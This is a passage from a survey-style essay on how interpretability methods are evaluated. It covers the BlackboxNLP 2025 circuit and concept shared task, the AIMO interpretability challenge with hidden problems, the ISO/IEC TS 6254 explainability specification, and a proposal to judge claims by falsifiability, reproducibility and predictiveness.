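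*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and one team entered two for finding concepts. Eight of the nine people on the concept team were also on one of the circuit teams. Another circuit team included Arad and Belinkov, who were among the organisers, so only two separate groups had no part in running the competition.

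These are the circuit results for the John-and-Mary task on the private test set:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (existing method) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of several methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better selection of connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The entrants clearly improved on the existing method in places. Averaging several methods raised CPR substantially on GPT-2. But Arad and colleagues find no clear winner, since the best method depends on the metric. The best entries differ by only 0.01 on CMD, and the organisers report no margins of error. The path method did well on GPT-2 but nearly as badly as random circuits on Qwen, so a paper that tested only GPT-2 would have been misleading. The averaging method has results for only 3 of the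 11 combinations of model and task. A competition this small can show that an existing method can be beaten, but it is poor evidence about which approach is best.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe how they developed the entry with the organisers. One step kept only connections whose estimated effect had a consistent direction across resampled data. On Qwen's validation data for the John-and-Mary task, this step alone raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. The team therefore chose a different combination of steps for each metric, and for CMD it also tuned one setting for each model and task. On the public test data, its choices beat the standard procedure in four of six cases on each metric.

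All of this was within the rules, since validation data is meant for tuning. But it means that people do better on the leaderboard when they know which score they are aiming for. Someone who wants to understand a new model for their own purposes has no such score to tune against.

The concept track had a more worrying case. These figures are percentages of successful swaps for facts about cities in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

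| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations at once | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Ordinary dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step (entry) | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS with a small extra network (entry) | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The two entries gained up to 12 points over DAS. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any concept, even one the model doesn't have, because the method can learn the concept itself during training. A private test set doesn't prevent this, since a concept the method has learned will also work on new examples. Arad and colleagues call for further controls. Random baselines would be a natural choice, because a method that succeeds equally well on a random network must be supplying the concept itself.

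Hidden answers therefore stop entrants from fitting their methods to the test items, but not from exploiting the metric. The competition also shows a benefit of openness, because its organisers raised the doubt in the report that announced the gains. Developers promoting their own method would have had less reason to do so.

### A contest with unpublished problems

The AIMO challenge does more to keep the answers from entrants. Mathematicians turn olympiad problems into short programs that compute the right answer for any suitable numbers. The organisers can then change the side lengths of a triangle, for example, and see whether a model that solved the original still succeeds. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model is robust to that change. Running the model on many variants determines the correct prediction, so it does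 not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation.

The test uses 30 unpublished problems, which stay on the organisers' servers. Entries run there without an internet connection, the organisers limit the number of submissions, and entrants may not train on labelled examples of the changes used in the test. But the planned leaderboard shows results on the hidden problems in real time, so an entrant can still learn a little about them from each submission.

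Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on one model. A probe of its activations was right 58.4% of the time, and a method based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants may use any signal from the model, including statistics that don't require looking inside it, so a winning entry could predict failure very well without explaining anything. AuditBench had the same problem with its black-box tools. According to the schedule of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, submissions closed on October 25, 2026, and the organisers will hold the workshop on December 11.

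The organisers set a task that gives no explanation method an obvious advantage, and outsiders can easily understand what success means. Even so, the same people often build methods and evaluate them at different times. Philipp Mondorf and Barbara Plank entered the 2025 shared task and helped to set up the AIMO challenge a year later. They also co-wrote the paper behind the stronger of the challenge's two simple methods. This overlap is probably unavoidable in a small field, because few other people know enough to design a good test. Publishing the code and full results is therefore more important than finding evaluators with no stake.

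### A standard without a pass mark

A formal standard could in principle take the choice of metric away from researchers. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. According to ISO's summary (2025), it "describes approaches and methods" and gives guidance on which suit which aims. The scope described there does not include setting a metric or a pass mark.

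The March 2025 ISO draft lists the aims of different groups, including users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people an AI system makes decisions about. It then covers explainability at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, and classifies explanation methods by properties such as their form and audience. Nearly thirty pages describe methods, while about two cover how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. An annex covers risks such as confirmation bias, over-interpretation and overly persuasive explanations.

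The definitions matter more to the dispute than the lack of a threshold. The draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which is enough to support the decision but makes no assumption about what affected it. Either counts as an explanation once it is put into words people can understand. A company could therefore offer a convincing justification unrelated to how its system reached the decision, and it would still count as an explanation under the draft. Jacovi and Goldberg would call it plausible but not faithful. The draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect and the system's actual decisions, but an explanation can match those decisions without describing the process behind them.

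A single pass mark could not suit every user, just as Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that no universal benchmark could. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues don't combine SAEBench's eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. But users' different needs justify setting several pass marks rather than none. A standard could require a company to name the audience and the task, test the explanation on that task and publish the result. Until a standard requires this, a shared vocabulary makes companies' claims easier to compare, but each company can still choose the evidence for its own claims.

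### Standards for claims

In a May 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues apply standards to researchers' claims rather than to how they score them. They call a claim falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and survives small changes to the input, and predictive if it states in advance what the model will do in untested conditions.

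They give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well, but only "doctor" suggests that the model is biased. No score on that data could distinguish the labels. A new sentence about a woman who is a doctor could, because the two labels lead to different predictions about how the neuron will respond.

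Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights (how much the model draws on each word) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the families meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility because their features depend on their training data. In one case, researchers found a refusal feature in chat conversations that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do well on falsifiability because people can change a concept and see whether the output changes as expected. When doctors corrected the concepts in one such model, its assessments of knee X-rays improved. However, a list of concepts made for one task rarely transfers to another.

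These ratings are judgements. Lee and colleagues give no procedure or threshold for them, and five of the twelve are "maybe", so another group could reasonably fill in the table differently. Rating whole families is also odd, since one researcher may state a claim about a probe precisely enough for it to be refuted and another may not.

The approach still has an advantage over benchmarks, because anyone who doubts a falsifiable claim can devise a new test of it, whereas a benchmark's designers decide which tests count. This weakens the developer's control over evaluation without giving that control to another small group. But someone has to take the trouble to test the claim, while a leaderboard at least ensures that each entry gets tested. Barez and colleagues hope to turn their five dimensions of evaluation into shared benchmarks, but they consider it an open question how to compare methods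 with different goals fairly and which criteria to put first.
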